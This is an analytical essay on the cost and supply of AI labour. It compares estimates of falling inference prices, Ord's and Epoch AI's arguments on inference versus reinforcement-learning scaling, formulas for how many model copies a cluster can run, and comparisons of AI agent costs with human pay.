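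Half of the cumulative fall came in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the index. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. The estimated annual fall ranges from 1.4-fold to 2.4-fold, depending on how Zhu handles errors in the capability scale and whether the scale includes six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. Leaving out these benchmarks hardly changes the ranking of the models, but it changes the estimated distances between them, which the index is based on.

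| Source | What stays constant | What the price measures | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, early estimate | A benchmark score | A token | 9- to 900-fold |
| Roodman | A benchmark score | A question, by the cheapest route | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark score | A whole benchmark, for the best-value models | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu, hedonic index | Capability across many benchmarks | A token, averaged over models on sale | 1.7-fold |
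| Zhu, matched models | The model | A token | 1.07-fold |

Zhu's index averages over the whole market, while Roodman follows the cheapest option. That difference alone doesn't explain the gap between their results, because Zhu found that even the lowest price per token fell only 2.3-fold a year among models in the top quarter of capability by January 2025 standards. The unit of measurement probably matters more. If a model reaches the same answer with a tenth of the tokens, the cost Roodman measures falls tenfold, but the price per token Zhu measures doesn't change.

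Zhu also tried to build an index of cost per task, but could not tell from the data whether that cost had risen or fallen. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month, and the series covered only 14 of the 87 models on Roodman's frontier. The result therefore neither supports nor contradicts the 13-fold figure. Roodman's and Gundlach's estimates are relevant to somebody who needs a fixed benchmark score and can switch models freely. Zhu's index is closer to what a statistical agency would need to track the price of AI services.

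These estimates all use prices, which can differ from what providers spend. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's summary, suggested that the curve would be much flatter if it included the losses that investors cover. The concern is reasonable, but prices for open models have also fallen, which suggests that subsidies do not explain most of the decline.

Another reader, Mira, objected that finished work also requires retries, surrounding software and a person to approve the result, and expected the total cost to fall much more slowly. The invented example supports this, since making model B's tokens 13 times cheaper would lower its cost per success with a $1 check only from $1.31 to $1.25.

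### Is inference a lasting burden?

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord argues that AI progress now depends on spending that recurs every time a model is used. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to make productive use of longer reasoning, and the user pays for that longer reasoning each time. Further training could in principle improve answers without lengthening them, but Ord finds that such training has poor returns.

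In the two charts that OpenAI published with o1, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score on the AIME mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. That is roughly half the slope, so reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain, or a 10,000-fold increase. This figure is rounded, and the charts' endpoints give about 4,300. But *How well does RL scale?*, the essay version, adds a chart for o3 on which 10,000 times more training raised the score from about 26% to 88%, close to what Ord's rule predicts.

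Ord (2025) also divided the improvement from reasoning training into two parts. On a chart of score against output length, a reasoning model's scores at different effort levels form a line. Ord counted the jump from the original model up to this line as a gain from training, and the further rise along the line as a gain from inference. By this measure, inference accounted for 82%, 63% and 92% of the gains on three benchmarks.

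The division tells us more about who pays for the improvement than about what causes it. Climbing the line costs money on every query, but a model without the training could not climb it at all, and Ord describes the inference gains as something the training enabled.

Ord concludes that developers could scale up reinforcement learning so quickly only because they started with very little of it, and that such increases will soon be impractical. Most further gains from this approach would then require orders of magnitude more reasoning tokens.

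Epoch AI replied in February 2026 and accepted much of this. It agreed that when more inference can get a model to solve a task, increasing inference often looks more efficient than increasing reinforcement learning. It also agreed that training lets models solve harder tasks largely by enabling them to make good use of longer outputs, which users have to pay for. It thought the returns to inference might be even better than Ord's figures suggest, because those figures mostly leave out methods such as sampling many answers and choosing the best.

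Its main objection was that the cost falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell roughly threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimated that costs generally fall 5- to 10-fold a year. At tenfold a year, a job that an AI could first do for $50,000 would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

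Developers can lower the cost of a finished piece of work in several ways. They can train a small model on the reasoning of a large one, which is called distillation, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its own search. They can train models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. They can also run each forward pass more cheaply on better chips and software.

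Epoch AI also doubted the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and Ord's slopes are based on few data points. Gains also depend on the training method. In a comparison at much smaller scales, one reinforcement learning method improved scores more than twice as much as another with each tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient at first, because it was a small share of the total cost.

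These are good reasons to distrust the exact number, but weaker reasons to doubt that longer outputs cause much of the gain, which Epoch AI accepts. Epoch AI also gave reasons why the fall in costs might slow down. Models below a certain size probably lack strong general abilities, and heavily distilled models seem more brittle. Heavily distilled models also do unusually well on benchmarks, so benchmark prices may exaggerate the savings in real work. Roodman's report later in the year gave a faster decline than Epoch AI had assumed in February, but it also relied on benchmarks, so the same doubt applies to it.

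### Last year's best and this year's best

Ord and Epoch AI largely describe the costs of different buyers. Gundlach and colleagues measured both trends in the same data. The cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, while the cost of running the newest leading models on the benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. They cite OpenAI's o3, which cost about $3,000 per task at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* describes these opposing trends as a problem for people who test AI systems, since results that are expensive now may soon be cheap enough for anyone to obtain.

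Suppose the best available model costs $10 per task, each year's best model costs three times as much as the previous year's, and the price of any given level of performance falls to a seventh each year. Both rates are invented but within the ranges that Gundlach and colleagues found.

| What the buyer uses | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the best available | $10 | $30 | $90 |
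| Always last year's best | – | $1.43 | $4.29 |
| Always the level that is best now | $10 | $1.43 | $0.20 |

As Epoch AI argued, a buyer whose needs stay the same soon pays almost nothing, but one who always needs the best faces a rising bill, as Ord argued. Staying a year behind cuts the bill by a factor of 21 at any moment, but the bill still triples every year. High costs are therefore temporary for any particular task but lasting for work that requires keeping up with the newest models, such as defending computers against attackers who use them.

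Higher spending also accounts for part of what looks like technical progress. Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast when they held the cost of running the test constant. Holding cost constant made much less difference in mathematics and software. They suggest that reinforcement learning had helped more in those areas, and that it does not directly raise inference costs. Ord would dispute that it doesn't raise costs, because he thinks the training helps by making outputs longer.

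A cheap new model may not match an older expensive one in every respect. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* compares GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.5, a flagship that OpenAI released eleven weeks earlier at five times the price per token. Luna scored higher on 9 of 23 benchmarks and lower on the other 14, and it was much worse at recalling details from long texts.

*Razavi-Bench* shows how costs rise near the top of the scale at a single point in time. The test's 150 answers cost under $3 for a score of about 88% and $8 for about 95%. Reaching the top score, 3.5 points higher, costs another $20. Each point costs about 70 cents between 88% and 95%, and almost $6 after that. People can now get reliable answers to nearly two thirds of the questions for about a cent each, so extra spending helps only with the rest.

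The same test shows that the cost of reaching a given score can fall without the typical answer becoming much cheaper. On questions that both older and recent models answered with full credit, the median correct answer cost 5.2 cents from models before 2026 and 3.9 cents from those since July 2026. The median fell because cheaper models now answer correctly. Within each question, though, the cost of a correct answer rose because answer length grew faster than token prices fell.

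In the robot study, more reasoning raised the success rate by 14.6 percentage points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 17.2 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and added about $0.90 to the cost of each episode. Each additional success therefore cost about $6 with Opus and $5 with Sonnet.

### Longer tasks

The cost of running a single model can also rise quickly with the length of the task. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord examined results from METR, an organisation that rates AI agents by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. Ord puts GPT-5's cost at about $13 per hour of human working time for 45-minute tasks and $120 per hour for two-hour tasks. At those rates, the longer task costs about $240 and the shorter one about $10, a 25-fold difference for a task less than three times as long.

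Epoch AI replied that this analysis covered only models that were the best available at release, so it could not show how much cheaper the same tasks became later. The objection is fair, but the steep rise in cost within one model's range is a separate finding. It means the average cost of an agent's work depends heavily on how close the tasks are to the limit of its abilities.

Part of the rise may follow from reliability. *Agent economics*, a forum post with a simple cost model, uses Ord's idea that an agent has a "half-life", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If the risk of a fatal mistake is the same in every minute of work, an agent with half-life h succeeds on a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/h). If each hour of work costs k, then

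expected cost per success = k · t · 2^(t/h)

With a half-life of one hour and a cost of $1 per hour, each success costs $2 on a one-hour task, $64 on a four-hour task and $2,048 on an eight-hour task. A tenfold price cut would extend the task a user could get for $2,048 from eight hours to about 10.9, while doubling the half-life at the old price would extend it to about 14.3.

The formula treats every long task as a single attempt in which any mistake makes the whole task fail. But agents correct some of their own mistakes, and people can check many jobs in stages. If the user could divide the eight-hour task into eight one-hour stages, check each one and repeat only those that failed, the expected cost would be $16 plus the cost of the checks.

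## How should one estimate the cost and supply of AI labour?

The simplest method is to treat an AI system as a machine with a fixed running cost. One compares the hourly cost of running one copy with the wage of a person who does the same work, then divides the number of available chips by the number each copy needs. This suits a system that always works at the same quality for the same cost. GPT-3 came close to that, and in 2021 people used the method to debate whether running costs would limit much larger models.

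### The debate of 2021

The argument took place on LessWrong, an online forum where many members discuss the long-term effects of AI. The opening post questioned the common assumption that training is expensive but inference is cheap, so a company with a human-level model could immediately deploy an almost unlimited number of copies. GPT-3 cost 6 cents for 750 words. At the same price per parameter, a model a thousand times as large would cost $60 for the same length, about what a good human writer charges. The post also suggested that a transformative model would need more copies than the roughly 8 billion people alive, and that running them would take many new supercomputers.

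Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, replied that hardware performing 100 trillion operations a second costs well under $1 an hour to rent. He thought a model that could compete with trained people would transform the economy if it used that much compute, or even a thousand times as much.

These figures are further apart than they look. GPT-3 takes about 350 billion FLOP per token, so a model a thousand times as large would take 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP. Christiano's hardware would generate about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) an hour with such a model. That much text would cost less than $1 by his estimate and $60 by the post's.

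Most of the gap arises because the post used a selling price and Christiano used a hardware cost. For GPT-3, the two approaches differed by a factor of about 250. Another participant pointed out that OpenAI was presumably charging far more for GPT-3 than it cost to run, and expected competition to bring the price down. An earlier forum post, *Are we in an AI overhang?*, also started from running costs. It took the electricity figure from the GPT-3 paper, multiplied it by five to cover hardware, and got $2 a page for a model a thousand times as large as GPT-3, which it called very cheap.

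Christiano's hardware figure was somewhat optimistic. He based it on a cloud server with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs, which cost $11.57 an hour when reserved for three years, and on a speed of 624 trillion operations a second per GPU. A100s reach that speed only with networks in which half the parameters are zero. With ordinary networks the limit is 312 trillion, so 100 trillion operations a second would cost 46 cents an hour if the chips were never idle. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) assumes that inference uses only 5 to 30% of a chip's capacity, which would raise the cost to between $1.50 and $9 an hour. Christiano noted that renting without a reservation cost about ten times as much.

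The opening post's author accepted that Christiano's number was probably more realistic, and restated the claim as a warning that inference cost might become a bottleneck. Christiano agreed that if such a model suddenly appeared, a hardware shortage would slow its spread for a while.

Christiano expected that a buyer who paid a thousand times as much would get a model running a thousand times faster than a person. The post's author doubted this, because large networks have many layers that must run one after another. Erdil's later calculations support the doubt, since they give GPT-3 a top speed of 148 tokens a second on H100s, perhaps 18 times the speed of human thought.

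All these estimates assume that a human-level model would write its answer straight out. The opening post noted briefly that its figures allowed for no revision. This assumption turned out to matter a lot, because reasoning models generate far more text than appears in their final answers.

### How many copies can a training cluster run?

A developer that has just trained a model owns or rents the chips it trained on, and can use them to run copies. Let N be the number of parameters each token uses, D the number of training tokens, and T the length of training in seconds. Training takes about 6·N·D FLOP, so the cluster performs 6·N·D/T FLOP a second. A copy that writes r tokens a second uses 2·N·r. Dividing one by the other gives

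copies = (6·N·D / T) / (2·N·r) = 3·D / (T·r)

The size of the model cancels out, because a larger model needs more chips to run each copy but also needed proportionally more chips to train in the same time.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and each copy writes 10 tokens a second. The cluster can then run about 520,000 copies. If the work needs 100 times as many tokens, because the model reasons at length or makes many attempts, the same chips can do the work of only about 5,200 copies.

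Ten tokens a second is close to Epoch AI's estimate of the speed of human thought. Epoch AI assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Running around the clock, the cluster in the example could generate 450 billion tokens a day. That would equal the output of 1.9 million people if the model did as much with each token as a person does.

The hourly cost also rises with the number of tokens used. A copy writing 10 tokens a second produces 36,000 an hour, which cost 36 cents at GPT-5's price of $10 per million. If the same work takes 100 times as many tokens, an hour of it costs $36, which is more than many people earn in an hour.

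The formula assumes that the chips use as much of their arithmetic capacity in inference as in training, but they usually use less because memory traffic slows text generation. If training used 40% of the chips' arithmetic capacity and inference 10%, the cluster would run 130,000 copies instead of 520,000, and long texts would reduce the number further. The formula also counts only the tokens a model writes, although an agent may read far more than it writes.

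Other omissions make the formula too pessimistic. A trained model can often run with less precise numbers than were used in training, which makes each operation cheaper. A developer can also train a smaller model to imitate the large one. In the 2021 debate, Gwern argued that the most reliable way to get a small, fast model is to train a big, slow one first.

Developers also won't normally use the whole cluster to serve customers, because they need chips to train the next model. Epoch AI estimated that about 44% of OpenAI's compute went to inference in 2025.

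### Seven million digital workers

Epoch AI used a more direct method in October 2025 to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy. It first estimated how many tokens GPT-5 could generate in a day. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for inference, enough for roughly 10^25 FLOP a day, and each token took between 100 and 600 billion FLOP, which gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate from the number of ChatGPT messages gave about 20 trillion, and Epoch AI settled on a median of 19 trillion.

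The harder step was deciding how many tokens make up a day's work. Epoch AI tried both the 240,000 tokens of human thought and an estimate based on METR's tests of software tasks, where GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour.

| What counts as a day's work | Tokens per day | Workers from 19 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| As many tokens as a person thinks | 240,000 | 80 million |
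| Eight one-hour tasks, 100,000 tokens each | 800,000 | 24 million |
| Eight one-hour tasks, 1 million tokens each | 8 million | 2.4 million |

Combining the two approaches gave a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. In the table, the chips and the model stay the same, and the 33-fold difference between the first and last rows comes entirely from the number of tokens a day's work takes.

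An older method divides the available compute by an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP a second, OpenAI's chips would have matched only about 100,000 people. Even if the brain figure is right, this is a poor way to estimate labour supply, because a language model need not use as much computation as a brain for the same work. GPT-5 could translate a text using far fewer tokens than it would take to write out a human translator's thoughts, and it could not do some other jobs with any amount of compute. Epoch AI's figure of 7 million covers only the tasks GPT-5 could perform.

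The stock of chips has grown since then. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with its compute spending growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. At $2 per GPU-hour, $10 billion would rent about 2.3 million H100s for the quarter, roughly twice what OpenAI had for all purposes in 2025. The real number of chips must differ, because the spending covers newer chips and other infrastructure. It also covers training, so it doesn't measure labour supply.

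### Choosing a level of performance

A system with adjustable search or reasoning has no single running cost, so an estimate has to name a level of performance, S, and read s⁻¹(S), the spending needed to reach it, off the performance-cost curve. The number of tasks that a budget can pay for is then

supply = budget / s⁻¹(S)

*Metrics of model ability* notes that s⁻¹(S) is finite only if the system can reach S. If its curve levels off below S, extra chips do not increase the supply of labour at that level.

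Sun and colleagues' results on DeepSWE, the set of long software tasks, show how sensitive the answer is. The table applies their average costs to a budget of $1 million, with one retry after a failure.

| Model and effort | Share solved | Cost per task | Tasks attempted | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna, extra high | 70.6% | $0.43 | 2,330,000 | 1,640,000 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, low | 59.6% | $1.69 | 592,000 | 353,000 |
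| GPT-5.6-sol, low, then extra high | 76.8% | $3.80 | 263,000 | 202,000 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, extra high | 79.9% | $6.04 | 166,000 | 132,000 |

A buyer who can accept a 70% success rate gets 14 times as many attempts as one who needs 80%. An estimate should use the cheapest model and setting that reach the required level, which rules out sol at low effort. It should also include a date, because the cost of a given level of performance has been falling about 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

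"Human-level" is too vague to serve as S. In the 2021 debate, Christiano guessed that if everyone trained extensively at Go, about ten stones of handicap would separate an unusually bad player from the best. He also guessed that near AlphaZero's strength, doubling the size of the network was worth about one stone. Ten stones would then correspond to ten doublings, so the compute for a forward pass in a "human-level" program would vary about a thousandfold depending on which human it had to match.

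### What does a Go master cost?

In the same debate, Gwern claimed that AI Go masters cost more to run than human ones for only a few months in mid-2016. DeepMind published what hardware it used, which allows a rough test. The table assumes that each chip cost $2 an hour, which is a guess because DeepMind's chips were not for rent at the time. For comparison, suppose a human master charges $100 an hour.

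| Program | Date | Chips | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 176 GPUs | $352 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 48 TPUs | $96 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4 TPUs | $8 |

On these assumptions, AlphaGo Fan cost more than a human master and AlphaGo Lee cost about the same. AlphaGo Master, which was much stronger than either program, cost far less. It would have matched the human's $100 only if each TPU had cost $25 an hour. Gwern was therefore probably right that the expensive period was short. It seems to have begun in October 2015, when AlphaGo first beat a professional, and ended by the start of 2017, though we can't tell exactly when from the hardware. The comparison leaves out the cost of developing and training the programs, which would be large for a single game but negligible if spread over millions.

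AlphaGo Zero further reduced the compute needed for professional-level play. Its network had a rating of 3,055 with one forward pass per move. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) puts the world's best players in the low 3,000s on this scale, but that is probably too low. AlphaGo Lee had a rating of 3,739 and beat Lee Sedol by four games to one, which implies a gap of about 240 points. This suggests a rating of around 3,500 for Lee, although five games are too few for a precise estimate. If each doubling of evaluations per move added 150 points, starting from one evaluation, AlphaGo Zero would have needed only about eight per move to match him.

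Today's programs can still cost more than a person if they search enough on each move. Wang and colleagues report that KataGo takes over an hour per move at ten million visits on high-end consumer hardware, which is at most about 2,800 visits a second. At that speed, the 4,096 visits that already make it much stronger than the best humans take about a second and a half. If KataGo makes 150 moves in a game on hardware that costs $2 an hour, the game costs about 13 cents, compared with $200 for a human master who plays for two hours at $100 an hour. But at ten million visits per move, the same 150 moves would take over 150 hours and cost more than $300. The number of visits a buyer needs also depends on the opponent, since even ten million per move usually failed against the ring attack.

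### When does extra computation pay?

Extra computation is worth buying if it increases the expected value of the result by more than it costs. If it raises the chance of success by Δp, a success is worth V and the extra cost is Δc, the condition is

Δp · V > Δc

V depends on quality in very different ways for different kinds of work. In a contest, any edge over a rival has value. Suppose two equal chess programs play for $10,000, which they divide in proportion to their scores, and each spends $100 a game on search. Assume that each doubling of search adds 41 Elo points, as Braun found for the longest searches. If one player doubles its search, its expected share rises from 50% to 55.9%, a gain of $587 for an extra $100. A second doubling adds $572 for $200, and a third adds $541 for $400. A fourth would add about $500 for $800, so the player stops after three.

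The rival can do the same calculation. Once both spend $800, they are level again and each has paid $700 more than at the start. Neither can gain by cutting back or by doubling again. Demand for computation can therefore be high in contests even when the spending leaves neither side ahead. This is partly true of trading and computer security.

In routine work, quality beyond what the customer needs seldom adds much value. Suppose an acceptable reply to a customer is worth $2, and a model produces one 95% of the time at a setting that costs 1 cent per reply, or 97% of the time at a setting that costs 20 cents. The more expensive setting adds 4 cents of expected value per reply but costs 19 cents more. It would be worth using only if an acceptable reply were worth more than $9.50.

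The same calculation applies to the DeepSWE results. When GPT-5.6-sol starts at extra high effort, rather than at low effort and moving up after a failure, it solves another 3.1% of the tasks and costs $2.24 more per task. Each additional solved task costs about $72. A company might pay that for work that would take an engineer several hours, but not for a small correction.

In discovery work, one success may pay for many failures. Suppose an attempt costs $100 and has a one in a thousand chance of producing a result worth $1 million. A success then costs $100,000 on average, and each attempt has an expected profit of $900. The buyer still needs enough money to keep going after many failures, since there is a 37% chance that a thousand attempts all fail. Checking also has to be cheap. If having an expert check each attempt's result cost $1,000, each attempt would lose $100 on average.

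AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for formal proofs, solved 45.5% of Putnam contest problems with 50 TPU-days of compute per problem and 56.1% with 500. At an assumed $2 per TPU-hour, the extra compute costs $21,600 per problem attempted, or about $204,000 for each additional problem solved. A company or a government might pay that much for a proof that an important piece of software is secure, but not for the answer to a contest problem.

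Ord points out that a user can match inference spending to the task, perhaps spending 1,000 times as much on a hard mathematics problem as on a simple one. Users do not have this choice when training is scaled up instead, because a bigger model costs more to run on every task. He suggests two signs that a task will benefit from extra inference: people have to reason about it methodically, and it takes them a long time.

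A few demanding tasks can use most of the compute. If 1% of tasks get 1,000 times the usual compute, the average task takes 0.99 + 10 = 10.99 times as much. The demanding 1% take up 91% of the compute, and the same chips complete about one eleventh as many tasks. An estimate of AI labour supply based on the compute a typical task uses would therefore be about eleven times too high.

### Human-level systems and the supply of copies

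In a report published by the research organisation GovAI in October 2025, Ord considers what happens if developers improve AI mainly by using more inference at deployment. He first concludes that fewer copies of each new model can run at once. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had estimated that the chips used to train a leading model could run "millions" of copies. Ord argues that if each task needs 100 times as much inference, the model can immediately take on only 1% as many tasks as an equally capable model that got its ability from training. The developer could instead run the original number of copies at a hundredth of the speed and get the same amount of work done per day.

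The factor of 100 probably overstates the difference on a fixed stock of chips, because a model that got its ability from training would also be larger. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of the report, gives a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of initial training, or about a fivefold increase. A hundredfold increase in inference would then replace about a 25-fold increase in training. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with 25 times the training compute has five times as many parameters, so each token takes five times as much compute. On the same chips, the model that relies on inference could therefore do about a twentieth as much work as the larger model.

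Ord's second conclusion is that the first human-level systems will cost more to run. If they were much cheaper than people from the start, a developer could deploy them at a large profit, spend the profit on chips and run more copies. Using ten times as much inference could raise their cost up to tenfold, which would weaken this feedback loop. The first systems might even cost more than the people they could replace. Researchers could then study them and governments could see them demonstrated before they had much effect on the economy.

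How long such a period would last depends on how quickly costs fall. If they fall tenfold a year, a system that at first costs ten times as much as a person will cost the same as the person after one year. In Go, the expensive period ended within about 15 months of AlphaGo's first win against a professional. Even if the price falls below the wage, a shortage of chips could still limit the number of copies.

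If AI depended more on inference, a thief who stole a model's parameters would also still have to pay to run it, as would anyone who downloaded an open model. Ord expects this to make stolen and open models somewhat less valuable for large-scale use. The cost of running a model wouldn't protect against someone who needed high performance on only a few tasks, such as planning an attack with a biological weapon. Each customer would also cost companies more to serve, which might leave more room for small competitors. Companies could spread inference across many data centres, because it doesn't need one enormous site as training does.

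Laws that regulate models by their training compute would work less well. The EU's AI Act applies extra requirements above 10^25 FLOP. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times as much inference and performs like one trained with 10^27. His rule of thumb gives nearly the same result, 10^26.8 FLOP, since 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. But the example assumes the model keeps improving over four orders of magnitude of inference, and Ord acknowledges that many methods level off sooner. As evidence that the range is growing, he notes that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. These are different models, so the comparison doesn't show that either could make good use of such a range.

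Ord's second scenario has very different effects on labour supply. A developer can use a lot of inference to produce good answers, then train a model to give similar answers without the extra inference. AlphaGo Zero learned this way from its own searches. According to Ord, it played 25,000 games in each round, which implies about 1,160 rounds over its 29 million games.

Using inference to generate training data adds to training compute in the copies formula but doesn't change the compute needed to run each copy. If the developer in the earlier example doubled its total training compute to generate this data, and still finished in 100 days, it would need twice as many chips. Those chips could then run 1.04 million copies. The developer could run only 5,200 copies if it instead had the original number of chips and a model that needed 100 times the tokens at deployment.

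Ord does not know whether many rounds of this process would work for language models. The gains might soon level off, or each round might need a larger model or too much time. Most written work also lacks the exact check that the rules of Go provide. If the process did work, it could speed up progress considerably, and companies could develop much stronger models before anyone outside knew about them. Estimates of labour supply based on public models would then be too low.

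### Comparing AI costs with human pay

In its estimate of digital workers, Epoch AI put the cost of a one-hour software task at $1 to $10 of GPT-5 tokens at list prices, compared with $50 to $100 in pay for an engineer. Ord had calculated a much higher cost for GPT-5, about $120 per hour of human work on two-hour tasks.

A later forum analysis, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting …*, argues that Ord's method exaggerates the cost. Ord took the spending limit at which a model's time horizon (the length of task at which it succeeds half the time) stops growing, and divided that limit by the horizon. But the last increases in the limit mainly help the model finish a few tasks that are much longer than the horizon. For GPT-5, the method in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by 1.6 hours. The analysis found that GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours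 cost a median of $1.29.

The objection is convincing about the typical cost of a successful run. In the analysis, leading models completed tasks near their time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and this ratio had not risen as models improved. With spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons still doubled about every three months. However, these figures come mostly from successful runs, and the tasks models succeed at may be the cheapest of a given length. The token prices were also approximate.

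The saving from using an AI agent depends on the cost of checking its work and redoing the tasks it fails, as well as the cost per attempt. Suppose a person would do a task for $100, an agent attempts it for $3 and succeeds half the time, and checking the result costs $10. If a person then does the tasks the agent failed, the average cost is $3 + $10 + 0.5 × $100 = $63. Making the agent free would lower this only to $60, while raising its success rate to 80% would lower it to $33.

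Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* also warns against ignoring the size of tasks. Models now use much more compute per task, partly because they do larger tasks. If a model uses ten times as many tokens on a job that would take a person ten times as long, the cost of replacing an hour of human work has not changed, and the same chips supply as much labour as before. The supply falls only if models use more tokens per hour of human work replaced.

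METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) compares people and agents across a range of budgets instead of at a single price. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. The agent gives better value below that budget, and the person above it. METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that people needed about 16 hours of work to make training 1% faster, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR stresses that this figure is very uncertain.

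METR then gave agents a version that people had already optimised heavily and let each run spend about $10,000, including the cost of experiments. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become …* reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The highest expenditure horizon was about $3,300. METR estimates that people would have achieved Opus 4.8's improvement for about $3,750, so a buyer who spent the whole $10,000 on the agent would have overpaid. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, so cheaper tokens alone would not have changed the result much.

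Spending a few thousand dollars on a second copy of the agent, instead of spending more on the first, does not avoid the diminishing returns. METR's explanation is that an agent may be able to find only certain kinds of improvement, so once one copy has found them, another copy starting from the improved version has little left to find. The copies formula treats every copy as an additional worker, which is reasonable when the copies handle separate customer requests but can be badly wrong when many copies work on the same problem.

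METR did not test models released later, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and their horizons could be much higher. If agents became better value than people at every budget, the two curves would no longer cross and the expenditure horizon would not exist. METR also tested agents only without human help. A person who chose well when to use an agent should do better than either alone, but METR cites an earlier experiment in which people with AI help did worse than people without it.
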